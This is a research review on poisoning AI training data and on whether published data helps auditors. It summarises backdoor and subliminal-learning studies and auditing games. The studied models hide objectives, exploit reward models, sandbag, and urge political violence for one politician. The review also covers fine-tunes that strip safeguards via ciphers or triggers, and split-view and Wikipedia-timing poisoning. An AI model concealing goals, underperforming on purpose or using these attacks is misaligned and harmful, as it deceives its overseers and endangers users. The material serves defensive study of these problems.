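Some poisoned data contains no trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarises an experiment that Daniel Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. They simulated an attack on The Pile, a popular open dataset for training language models, by adding false medical information to it and training models on the result.

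*Don't Trust Doctor LLM* quotes the team's summary, which says that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens made models more likely to spread medical errors. NYU Langone Health calls the increase in the risk of medical harm significant. In a training set of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is one million tokens, or a thousand articles of 1,000 tokens each.

That share is about six times larger than the share of poison in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest model. But the two experiments tested different things, and the near-constant number of poisoned documents may not apply to medical misinformation. Nothing in the clean data counteracts a made-up trigger, but accurate pages about a vaccine counteract false claims about it. A larger corpus has more accurate pages, so an attacker might need more false ones.

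An auditor looking for medical misinformation knows the subject and can use a program to compare claims with a database of established facts. AMPLYFI, a market intelligence company, reports that Alber and colleagues proposed a similar check on what models write, using a structured database of medical knowledge, because standard benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. AMPLYFI also reports that 27.4% of the medical concepts in The Pile come from parts of the dataset vulnerable to tampering. The figure is second-hand, but if it's roughly right, an auditor could start with those parts.

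Outsiders will have difficulty telling an attack from an honest mistake. The web contained many false medical claims before anyone thought of poisoning language models, and a planted article can look just like one written by a sincere believer. The difference hardly matters to the model's users, since both kinds of article teach it the same errors, and a developer could remove both without deciding who meant harm.

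### Reports of real attacks

Alber, Souly and their colleagues planted the poison themselves, but Banerjee and Aarne report what they regard as a real attack. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories. Banerjee and Aarne say that DeepSeek R1 learned from this text, and that this let users get past the model's safeguards.

DeepSeek publishes its models' weights but not their training data, so outsiders can't search it for the text. They can test whether the model responds to the trigger, but a model might also respond because it obeys similar instructions from anyone. Published data would let an auditor at least check whether the text was there and how often it appeared.

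Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, mention another example, in which somebody added hateful speech to a dataset of IMDb film reviews. They call it a real-world attack but don't explain who did it or how anyone noticed.

Birhane and Thiel found harmful material in public datasets, but nobody has shown that an attacker put it there to corrupt a model. Neither example is therefore a confirmed case of outsiders finding an attacker's poison by searching a published corpus. Even if there were no confirmed cases at all, it would be hard to tell whether attackers rarely try, few people have looked, or the poison is too well hidden.

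Wikipedia would be a sensible place to look for poisoned text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus. Wikipedia publishes periodic copies of its articles, and Esfandiari and colleagues describe how an attacker could edit pages just before a copy is made. The copy would keep the edit even if volunteers soon reversed it. An auditor with the training data could use Wikipedia's public edit history to list the edits in the data that volunteers later reversed. Most would be ordinary vandalism, but the auditor would have far less to check than the whole corpus.

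### Training data that looks unrelated to the behaviour

All these searches rely on poisoned text containing some sign of what a model will learn from it. In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, Alex Cloud and colleagues found an exception, which they call subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction about cats, but the fine-tuning makes it more likely to say "cat" when the researchers ask for its favourite animal.

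An auditor could read all of these training examples and find only numbers. Cloud says in IBM Think's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that the signals seem to be statistical fingerprints in the teacher's output and that "we don't know exactly how it works". Hughes reports in Live Science that models can also pick up violent tendencies from data that never mentions violence.

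According to Nature Asia, the effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student are the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1, and the researchers acknowledge that most of the traits they chose, such as favourite animals and trees, are simple. To use the effect, an outside poisoner would need a model closely related to the one under attack, which a malicious insider could get easily.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is also fragile. In the small open-weight models they studied, it depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute, leaving the original weights unchanged and training a much smaller set of numbers to add to them. The effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights.

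The model's preference for wolves also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals before fine-tuning, and in up to 50.4% after fine-tuning on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. Without the system prompt used in fine-tuning, the figure dropped to about 13%.

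If these results hold more widely, subliminal learning is a smaller threat in pretraining, which adjusts all the weights, than in low-compute fine-tuning. That is still uncertain because Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The signal may be partly detectable. Nief and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues, who looked for the places in the number lists where the teacher and the student would have predicted different tokens. When they excluded those tokens from training, the effect vanished. An auditor who suspected a particular trait could look for the same differences, but would need both models as well as the data.

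Records of where the data came from would help too. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic example, and treating examples from the model in training, or a close relative, with extra suspicion. This matters for fully open models because many of them learn partly from text that other models wrote. If the records name the model that wrote an example, an auditor can test that model's behaviour directly. The auditor might then notice that it keeps talking about cats, even if the numbers it generated look harmless.

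Other researchers have found more ways to hide poison from people who read the data. As Souly and colleagues note, *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz and colleagues, 2025) showed that a language model can learn an attacker's chosen response to a prompt even if neither appears in the training data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov and colleagues) found that a poisoned dataset can get past defenders who know exactly what the attack targets.

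Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects *Phantom Transfer* or subliminal learning in a dataset. Knowing which behaviour to suspect makes ordinary poison much easier to find, but it may not help at all against these attacks. An auditor who searches a corpus and finds nothing can reasonably rule out crude poison, such as repeated trigger strings or copied text, but not poison planted by a skilled attacker.

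### A claimed guarantee of detection

Esfandiari and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They claim to prove that anyone who poisons a dataset effectively also makes the attack detectable. They argue that poison can't change a model's behaviour as the attacker wants unless the poisoned data has some statistical relationship to the clean data, which a suitable test can detect. Their proof covers attackers with unlimited computing power, and their test, called the Conformal Separability Test, runs in a reasonable time.

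The guarantee requires that the data come from a source that was clean at some point, so that the auditor has something to compare it with. The clean data must also be exchangeable, which means that shuffling the examples would not change how probable the dataset is. The proof covers labelled data, such as photographs with the names of what they show, in which an attacker has planted a trigger. It doesn't cover tampering with the code that computes the loss.

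The theorem also guarantees only that the test will do better than guessing at whether somebody has poisoned a source. An auditor who learned that a collection of a billion documents was slightly more likely than not to contain poison would still have to find the 250 poisoned ones.

In practice the test did much better than the theorem requires. Esfandiari and colleagues compared it with the best existing method on two image collections. On GTSRB, a set of photographs of traffic signs, it missed poison 1.2% more often but raised 0.4% fewer false alarms. On CIFAR, it missed poison 0.5% less often and raised 0.2% fewer false alarms.

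The theorem doesn't contradict the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that some backdoors are undetectable, because the data in their example can be clean. *Phantom Transfer* and subliminal learning do involve the data, but they concern language models, and a corpus of web text doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions well. Nobody has a copy of the web known to be clean. Web pages also change all the time for innocent reasons, so a difference between one year's crawl and the next is weak evidence of an attack.

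A mail provider is in a better position because it could keep a set of messages that its staff had checked by hand, and compare each new batch of user reports with that set before adding the reports to the spam filter's training data. It would still have to allow for real changes in its customers' mail, such as the rush of invoices at the end of the tax year.

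## Auditing experiments with and without access to the training data

Researchers can measure how much disclosure helps an auditor by planting a fault in a model and giving auditors different levels of access to it. Several groups have done this since 2025, mostly with language models they fine-tuned to misbehave. Only a few let any auditor see the training data.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

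In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a goal that it would not reveal. Many developers train their models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. Reward models make mistakes, and the hidden goal was to give whatever answers these models score too highly, even if users would not want them.

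The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate. They then trained it on examples that exploited some of these errors, and then to conceal its objective.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. The successful teams searched the training data, tried unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to label.

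This is weak evidence about access. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the query-only team. The teams may also have differed in skill. Even if access explains the result, the three successful teams had both the data and the weights, so we can't tell from the game which of them mattered.

The training data was also unusually informative. Some of the documents described the errors the model had learned to exploit, so an auditor who found those documents had most of the answer. A poisoner would be unlikely to leave such an explanation in the data.

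Anthropic researchers later gave the same game to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent succeeded in 13% of attempts and often fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Four independent attempts with a 13% success rate would do about as well if someone could recognise the right answer, so the agents probably repeated many of each other's mistakes.

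### Varying access to the data

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested different kinds of access separately. They studied services that let customers upload examples to fine-tune a company's language model. A malicious customer can remove the model's safeguards by uploading examples that each look harmless.

The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4. With full access, it could read the fine-tuning data, get a summary of the whole dataset, query the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and write code. It could also test either version with 330 harmful requests and adapt those requests to what it had found in the data. It never had access to the weights. At the end of each audit, it gave the fine-tuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

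The researchers audited eight malicious fine-tunes and five harmless ones, each 20 times with each set of tools. They set the threshold for flagging a model so that 1% of the audits of harmless models gave false positives. At that threshold, the auditor caught 1.4% of the malicious cases when it could only query the models, 23.1% when it could only read the data, and 56.2% when it had every tool.

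Access to the training data helped because the auditor could use it to decide what to test. In one attack, the customer had fine-tuned the model to answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The auditor read three training examples, worked out the cipher and used it to ask how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned model answered. In another attack, the auditor found a trigger in the data and confirmed that the model dropped its safeguards when a message began with it. An auditor who could only send queries would have had to guess the cipher or the trigger.

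The exact percentages are less reliable than they look because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one audit. The best-performing auditor without its code-writing tool detected just 4.2% of malicious cases at that threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the two sets of tools scored 59.5% and 60.1%, so the large gap at 1% probably comes from a few high scores on harmless models. The advantage of seeing the data is more stable. At 5% false alarms, the auditor caught 43.1% of malicious cases with the data alone, compared with 6.9% with queries alone.

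Egler and colleagues' auditor did worst on subliminal learning, where the examples contained only numbers. It also had trouble with a cipher that hid words inside lines of poetry. When it read examples one at a time, it tended to miss an attack with ten malicious examples in a dataset of 1,000, but the summary of the whole dataset helped it find them.

Some false alarms were reasonable, since even well-meant fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Pooling audits helped here too. With access to only the training data and queries, an agent that reviewed ten earlier audits and then investigated further caught 49.4% of malicious cases with no false alarms. A single auditor with the same access caught 5.6%.

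### A model loyal to one politician

A backdoor without a fixed trigger phrase is harder to find by querying. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) fine-tuned small open-weight models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit a particular politician. The models did this only with users who already held extreme views that favoured the politician. They did so in about 70% of test conversations that met these conditions.

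Auditors who could only query the models tried five techniques, including asking directly and making the model continue a half-written confession. They found nothing, even when the researchers told them what kind of user set off the behaviour. Once they knew which politician the model favoured, the best technique worked in 17% of attempts.

Lamerton and Roger also tested a monitor that read only the training data. They diluted the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones, drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture, and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. At 6.25%, three of the five with the highest rating were poisoned, and at 3.125%, one of three was.

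These figures show how many of the monitor's flags were correct, but the monitor also missed some of the poison. A sample of 100 conversations from the first mixture should contain about 12 poisoned ones, and the monitor gave its top rating to five of those. One correct flag would probably still tell an auditor which politician to ask about, and the query-only auditors didn't know that.

The monitor gave its top rating to two of the clean conversations in each sample, or about 2%. That false positive rate is tolerable for a dataset of a few thousand conversations, but not for a corpus of a billion documents.

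Access to the model can also help where access to the data fails. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), audits of the trained model sometimes revealed the attack, although no data filter reliably stopped it.

### Auditors who never see the data

Most recent experiments withhold the training data from every auditor. Their results give some idea of how well auditors can manage without it.

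Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to disclose it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many pieces of raw text for the suspect model to continue.

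Some of the query tools appear to work by making a model reproduce parts of its training data. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had this model write the user's side of a conversation, the model wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the favouritism.

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) repeatedly fed a model's output back to it as the next input, so that the text drifted towards what the model had learned in fine-tuning. This exposed backdoors in five of six models, and 92% of the flags were correct. A single starting prompt worked only 19.2% of the time, so an auditor needs to try several. The auditor also has to recognise malicious output on sight.

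An auditor with the published data could skip this step and read the examples directly. But if such tools improve, publishing fine-tuning data will add less to what auditors can recover by themselves. The tools would probably help less with pretraining data, where the poisoned part is tiny.

Access to a model's internals had mixed results. Tools that examine internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on Sheshadri and colleagues' easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The same tools lowered the rate by three or four percentage points on models trained more strongly against confessing, partly because noisy results can send an agent after false leads. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for biases planted in medical models. All three tools that used internals helped uncover a racial bias,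 but one made an age bias harder to find.

Human auditors with access to the weights can do badly too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) examined whether a team could recognise models that deliberately underperform in tests. Two of the five models underperformed unless their input contained a password, which works like a trigger. The other three were harmless, but the researchers had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

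The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours on the models and classified one of the five correctly. The only model they recommended deploying was underperforming on purpose. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

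For one of the two, the password was the number of spaces used to indent a list of tools. The training data presumably contained both versions, but an auditor with the data would still have had to notice that the spacing mattered. The experiment involved only one team and five models, so it can't give a reliable failure rate.

Auditors in other studies also have no access to the training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares auditors who can query a poisoned model with auditors who also have its weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the auditor has the weights of the suspect model and of the model it was fine-tuned from, but may not run the suspect model.

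### Comparing the results

| Experiment | Fault planted | Access | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Hidden objective | Weights and training data | 3 of 3 teams |
| | | Queries | 0 of 1 team |
| Egler and colleagues | Eight malicious fine-tunes | Queries | 1.4% at 1% false alarms |
| | | Training data | 23.1% at 1% false alarms |
| | | Training data, queries and other tools | 56.2% at 1% false alarms |
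| Lamerton and Roger | Loyalty to a politician | Queries | 0%, or up to 17% if told which politician |
| | | Training data | 33% to 71% of top-rated conversations were poisoned |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 14 hidden behaviours | Chat | 35.5% |
| | | Best query tool | 58.0% |
| Hasan and Hossain | Backdoors | Queries | 5 of 6 models |
| Taylor and colleagues | Deliberate underperformance | Weights, without training the models | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
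| | | Weights, with training | 2 of 5 models classified correctly |

The success rates can be compared only within an experiment, because each group measured success differently. Egler and colleagues provide the best evidence that data access matters by itself, since they used the same auditor and the same models throughout. None of the experiments in the table tested whether seeing the training code helps.

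### Differences from a hidden attacker

The auditors knew something might be wrong. In the game Marks and colleagues ran, the model was certain to have a fault, so the teams could keep looking until they found it. Nobody measured how often they would have accused a clean model. Egler and colleagues included harmless models, but eight of their 13 fine-tunes were malicious. If only one fine-tune in 1,000 were malicious, an auditor with a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 false alarms for each real attack it caught.

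The datasets were also much smaller than a pretraining corpus, and poisoned data made up a larger share of them. Lamerton and Roger's most diluted mixture was 3.125% poisoned, about 20,000 times the share in the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned.

Fine-tuning may leave clearer traces in a model than pretraining does. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely. Like Taylor and colleagues, however, they trained their models to resist some kinds of audit, as a capable attacker would. Egler and colleagues mostly reused published attacks, which their auditor's training data may have described, so a new attack could be harder to recognise.

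Every experiment that gave auditors training data gave them the data actually used to train the model, so none tested auditors against a dishonest developer.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison the most advanced models. These exercises could test auditors on corpora of realistic size. To measure what publication adds, the organisers would need to give some auditors the data and code, withhold them from others, and include clean models without identifying them.

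## What attackers gain from knowing the data and the pipeline

The auditing experiments measured only how much access helps defenders. Whether publication is worthwhile also depends on how much it helps poisoners. In a well-known model of software security, the two effects cancel exactly.

### Anderson's model of open and closed systems

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, asked whether access to source code helps attackers or defenders more. He adapted a model that engineers use to predict how software becomes more reliable with testing.

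Suppose a program has many flaws, and random testing hits flaw *i* at an average rate of *E*<sub>i</sub> per hour. The chance that testers still haven't found it after *t* hours is exp(−*E*<sub>i</sub>*t*). They find the conspicuous flaws first and remove them, so after 10,000 hours most of the remaining flaws would each take more than 10,000 hours to turn up. Adding up all the remaining flaws, Anderson finds that the probability of a security failure in the next test is roughly

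*E* ≈ *K*/*t*

where *K* depends on the quality of the original code. Twice as much testing halves the rate at which anyone, including an attacker, runs into a flaw.

Suppose that keeping the source code secret makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the testers had the code and the attackers don't, the attackers' rate drops to *K*/(λ*t*). But if the testers didn't have the code either, their *t* hours were equivalent to only *t*/λ hours with it. That raises the attackers' rate by a factor of λ, which cancels the drop and leaves the rate at *K*/*t*.

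The table shows how long an attacker needs on average to find a flaw after 10,000 hours of testing, with *K* set to 1 and λ to 5. Anderson later quoted an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software.

| | Attackers have the code | Attackers lack the code |
|---|---|---|
| Testers had the code | 10,000 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Testers lacked the code | 2,000 hours | 10,000 hours |

Fully open and fully closed systems give the same 10,000 hours. Anything else that speeds up attackers and defenders equally, such as AI-assisted code review, also cancels out.

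A confidential audit gives 50,000 hours, which looks much better than either. Anderson replies that a company may have a few dozen testers who see the code and tens of thousands of outside users who test the product without it. Even if λ were 100, the outsiders would soon contribute far more testing in total, and the advantage would disappear. This reply is weaker for backdoors, because an outsider who can only query a model may have to guess an arbitrary trigger. λ could then be far above 100, and auditors with the data would do nearly all the useful testing.

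Anderson returned to the model in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005). The model assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to apply, that the flaws are independent and identically distributed, that people discover them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it is found. Anderson replied to readers who had taken his result to mean that openness makes no difference. He said that real systems often break the assumptions, and that the model helps people see which differences matter.

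Poisoning breaks all four assumptions:

- **Random discovery.** A poisoner already knows the trigger, so publication speeds up the search only for defenders and other attackers.
- **Many flaws.** Anderson imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find. An attacker finds one of them in about 1,000 hours, but a defender who spends a million hours has only about a 0.1% chance of having removed that particular one. A model with a single backdoor is easier to defend in this respect, because there is only one fault to find.
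- **Independence.** One attacker's poisoned documents often resemble each other, so a reviewer who finds one may quickly find the rest.
- **Immediate repair.** A backdoor in a language model may stay open to attack long after a reviewer has made it public.

The first and third differences make publication more useful to defenders than the model predicts, and the last makes it less useful.

Anderson's model better fits weaknesses in the pipeline itself, such as a download without an integrity check. Attackers and defenders both have to search for these, and the developer can usually fix them before the next training run. Publication should help both sides about equally if they search equally hard. Anderson doubts that they always do, because volunteers mostly fix the failures that annoy them, while a hostile government can assign many people to one obscure component.

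### Attackers who can see the training set

In *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks*, Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) compared two attackers to find out how much seeing the training data helps a poisoner. A data-aware attacker sees the clean training set before creating the poison. A data-oblivious attacker does not, but knows the learning algorithm and the probability distribution that the examples come from.

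In the spam filter example, suppose thousands of words are somewhat more common in legitimate mail than in spam. In the provider's 2,000 messages, one of these words, "meeting", happens to appear almost equally often in both, in 95 spam messages and 100 legitimate ones. An attacker who sees the messages needs only six false spam reports containing "meeting" to make the filter treat it as a sign of spam. The same attack on "invoice", which appears in 20 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones, takes 226 reports. An attacker who knows only how people generally use these words can't tell which one happens to be nearly even in the provider's data.

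Deng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for feature selection, in which a program picks out the few measurements that matter, such as the genes that predict how ill a patient will be. They study Lasso, a standard method that predicts the outcome from a weighted sum of the features. Lasso penalises large weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, and selects the features whose weights are not zero. The attacker may add *k* rows of data, each of limited size, and succeeds if they change which features Lasso selects.

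The theorem says that for any *k*, and any two probabilities ε<sub>1</sub> < ε<sub>2</sub> between 0 and 1, there is a problem with normally distributed data on which Lasso almost always selects the right features when nobody interferes, and

- every data-oblivious attacker wins with probability at most ε<sub>1</sub>;
- some data-aware attacker wins with probability at least ε<sub>2</sub>.

Setting ε<sub>1</sub> to 1% and ε<sub>2</sub> to 99% gives a problem in which an attack that would almost certainly fail becomes almost certain to succeed if the attacker can see the data.

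The proof relies on the small chance that, in any sample, an irrelevant feature happens to match the outcome so well that a little poison makes Lasso select it. With enough features, at least one will almost certainly be this vulnerable. A data-aware attacker can look for it, but a data-oblivious attacker has to guess, because every irrelevant feature is equally likely to be the vulnerable one and the limit on the size of each row prevents an attack on all of them at once.

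The researchers also tested attackers who saw between 0% and 100% of the data, in steps of 5%. On artificial data with 300 rows and 500,000 features, the attacker who saw nothing needed significantly more poisoned rows than the one who saw everything. In two sets of gene measurements, from 187 smokers and 171 patients, even an attacker who saw half the data couldn't identify the most vulnerable gene. Partial knowledge was more useful on images of handwritten digits, which are less noisy. For data as noisy as the gene measurements, a developer could probably publish a sample without helping this kind of attacker much, although auditors could search only that sample for poison.

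Deng and colleagues sketch a similar proof for classification, using points on a plane that a straight line divides into two classes. With poison equal to a fraction ε of the clean data, a data-aware attacker can raise the error rate by an amount proportional to ε, while a data-oblivious attacker can raise it by an amount proportional to at most ε². Ignoring constant factors, 1% poison would let the data-aware attacker raise the error rate by 1 percentage point and the data-oblivious attacker by at most 0.01 percentage points.

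They argue that this gives developers a security reason to keep training data private. They say this is different from security through obscurity because the attacker knows everything except which examples the developer drew, and they compare that random draw to the secret randomness in cryptography. The comparison works best for data such as a hospital's patient records, and less well for a corpus of web pages, since an attacker can download many of the same pages.

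The theorem also shows only that some problems have a large gap between the two attackers, and the researchers chose the number of rows and features to produce such a gap. It applies to attackers who exploit a coincidence in the clean data, but a backdoor attacker can invent a trigger instead. The 50 scams containing QX-4471 would work about as well with any other 2,000 ordinary messages, so hiding the ordinary messages would hardly hinder the attack.

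### Success rates by level of knowledge

Two years earlier, Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, had measured how a poisoning attack performs when the attacker knows less. FAIL stands for the four things they varied:

- **Features:** which of the system's measurements of each input the attacker knows.
- **Algorithm:** how much the attacker knows about the learning method and its settings.
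- **Instances:** which training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage:** which features the attacker can change.

Publishing the pipeline reveals the features and the algorithm, and publishing the data reveals the instances. Neither changes the attacker's leverage.

The StingRay attack makes a model misclassify one chosen input. Each poisoned example has a correct label and looks ordinary, but together they shift the model's decision about that input. An attacker with incomplete knowledge builds a stand-in model, tests the poison on it, and launches only the attacks that seem to work.

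The researchers tried this on a small neural network that classifies photographs and on a reconstruction of Drebin, a malware detector for Android apps. At each level of knowledge, they ran 100 attacks on the photograph classifier and 1,717 on the malware detector. The table shows how often the launched attacks succeeded against the real model.

| Attacker's knowledge | Photographs | Malware |
|---|---|---|
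| Everything | 70% | 50% |
| Only some features | 63% with 39% unknown, 71% with 66% unknown | 12% with 40% unknown, 3% with 80% unknown |
| Wrong algorithm or settings | 65% to 67% | 33% to 35% |
| Only part of the training set | 68% with 70% of it | 27% with 10% of it |

For photographs, knowledge made little difference. The attacker who was missing two-thirds of each picture did as well as the one who knew everything. In another test, an attacker with 50,000 images succeeded 62% of the time and one with 45,000 succeeded 69%. Suciu and colleagues suggest that the larger collection led the attacker to build the poison from images that were not in the real model's training data. Each rate comes from only 100 attacks, so the seven-point gap could also be chance.

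Knowledge helped attackers much more against the malware detector, and knowing its features helped most. An attacker who knew a fifth of the features expected 79% of attacks to work, based on tests, but only 3% did. Drebin's features include the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls, and publishing the extraction code would reveal them all. The researchers concluded that keeping features secret was the most promising defence for this kind of classifier. They found that keeping the training examples secret gave the photograph classifier limited protection.

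Limiting what attackers could change also worked in some systems. When a fully informed attacker could change only the features in an app's manifest, a file that describes the app, the attack's success rate fell from 50% to 32%. In a system that predicts data breaches at companies, attackers succeeded 63% of the time with broad influence over its inputs and 5% of the time with limited influence. A developer can restrict what outsiders can write even when everything else is public. However, limiting changes did not protect the photograph classifier. An attacker who could alter only three-quarters of the image still succeeded 78% of the time.

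Both studies predate today's large models. Drebin used a fixed list of hand-designed features, and Lasso selects features from such a list. A language model learns directly from text, so its developers have no feature list to hide. The nearest equivalents are their data filters and choice of sources.

Later work suggests that an attacker can poison a large model without knowing much about it. The backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted with 250 documents needed little knowledge of the pipeline. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) simulated an attacker who knew only a published list of images and captions in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, then trained a model on it to match images with text. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen image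 60% of the time. In a second test, it made a filter for sexual and other unsafe content flag a harmless image more than 90% of the time.

Both studies show that such attacks can succeed when the attacker knows little, but neither compared this attacker with a better-informed one, so they don't show how much additional knowledge would help.

### Datasets published as web addresses

Carlini and colleagues mainly study how an attacker gets poison into a dataset. Earlier researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker could do this.

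LAION-400M is a list of image addresses and captions, so its users download the images from the original websites, perhaps years after the list was compiled. If a website's domain name has expired by then, anyone can buy it and choose what those users download. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's compilers and its users see different content.

The table shows how exposed some of these datasets were. Carlini and colleagues counted only expired domains that a registrar was offering for sale.

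| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could control for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |

In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. That is 40 times as many as the researchers replaced in their experiment, although an attacker also needs images with suitable captions.

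Older lists tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have expired. Even COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because collecting it had taken nearly a year and some domains had already expired.

The researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets. They served no images, so they poisoned nobody's data, but they estimate that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. A developer that had already saved the images was safe from this attack, but anyone who downloaded them later was at risk, including any auditor who tried to reconstruct the dataset.

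**Scheduled copies.** In the paper's other attack, the attacker edits a Wikipedia page just before the site makes one of its regular copies, so that volunteers have no time to reverse the edit first. Wikipedia published the dates of these copies and worked through its articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes.

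About 32% of reversals took more than an hour. From this and the accuracy of their predictions, the researchers estimated that a well-timed attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, the figure that Souly and colleagues cite. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were more vulnerable. In practice, Wikipedia would probably block anyone who made malicious edits on that scale. The researchers tested the idea only by studying past edits.

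Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs of real abuse by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different images. They found one in CC3M, but its new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in a sample of a few thousand LAION-400M domains that they checked by hand. Both checks relied mainly on measures of visual similarity, which a careful attacker can fool. The results are reasonable evidence that nobody had carried out a large, crude attack by 2022, but they can't exclude a small one.

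An attacker could use the published address lists to find which domains to buy, but the researchers could also use them to measure the danger and warn the datasets' maintainers. If a developer had kept its list private, the attack would have been harder to aim, but outsiders could not have known that its data was exposed.

### Repairs and the cost of hashes

Dataset maintainers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of every image along with its address. Anyone who downloads the dataset can then discard images that have changed. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six datasets, including LAION-400M and CC3M, began to publish hashes. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program that made most of the requests they had logged.

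Hashes protect only people who check them. FaceScrub had hashes, but almost none of the programs people used to download it checked them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

Checking hashes also throws away a lot of good data. CC3M originally listed 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who checked every hash would therefore have lost the other 1.8 million, about 62% of the available images. Most of these had probably changed for innocent reasons, since websites often resize or compress their images. The loss might not be random either, because the dataset would lose more images from websites that update them often.

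Perceptual hashes are more tolerant, because they stay nearly the same when an image is only resized or compressed. But an attacker can alter an image harmfully without changing its perceptual hash, so these hashes don't solve the problem. Publishing the images themselves would solve it, if the law and storage costs allowed it.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes:

- **A random order.** If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, an attacker could no longer predict when it would reach a given page. By their estimate, this would protect 89.5% of articles, as long as attackers didn't keep restoring edits that volunteers had reversed.
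- **A delay.** Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Volunteers reverse about half of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a day's delay would remove most of what now gets through.

Wikipedia could announce either change without weakening it. The random order has to stay secret only until the copying is finished, and Wikipedia can draw a new one each time.

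### What knowing a filter is worth

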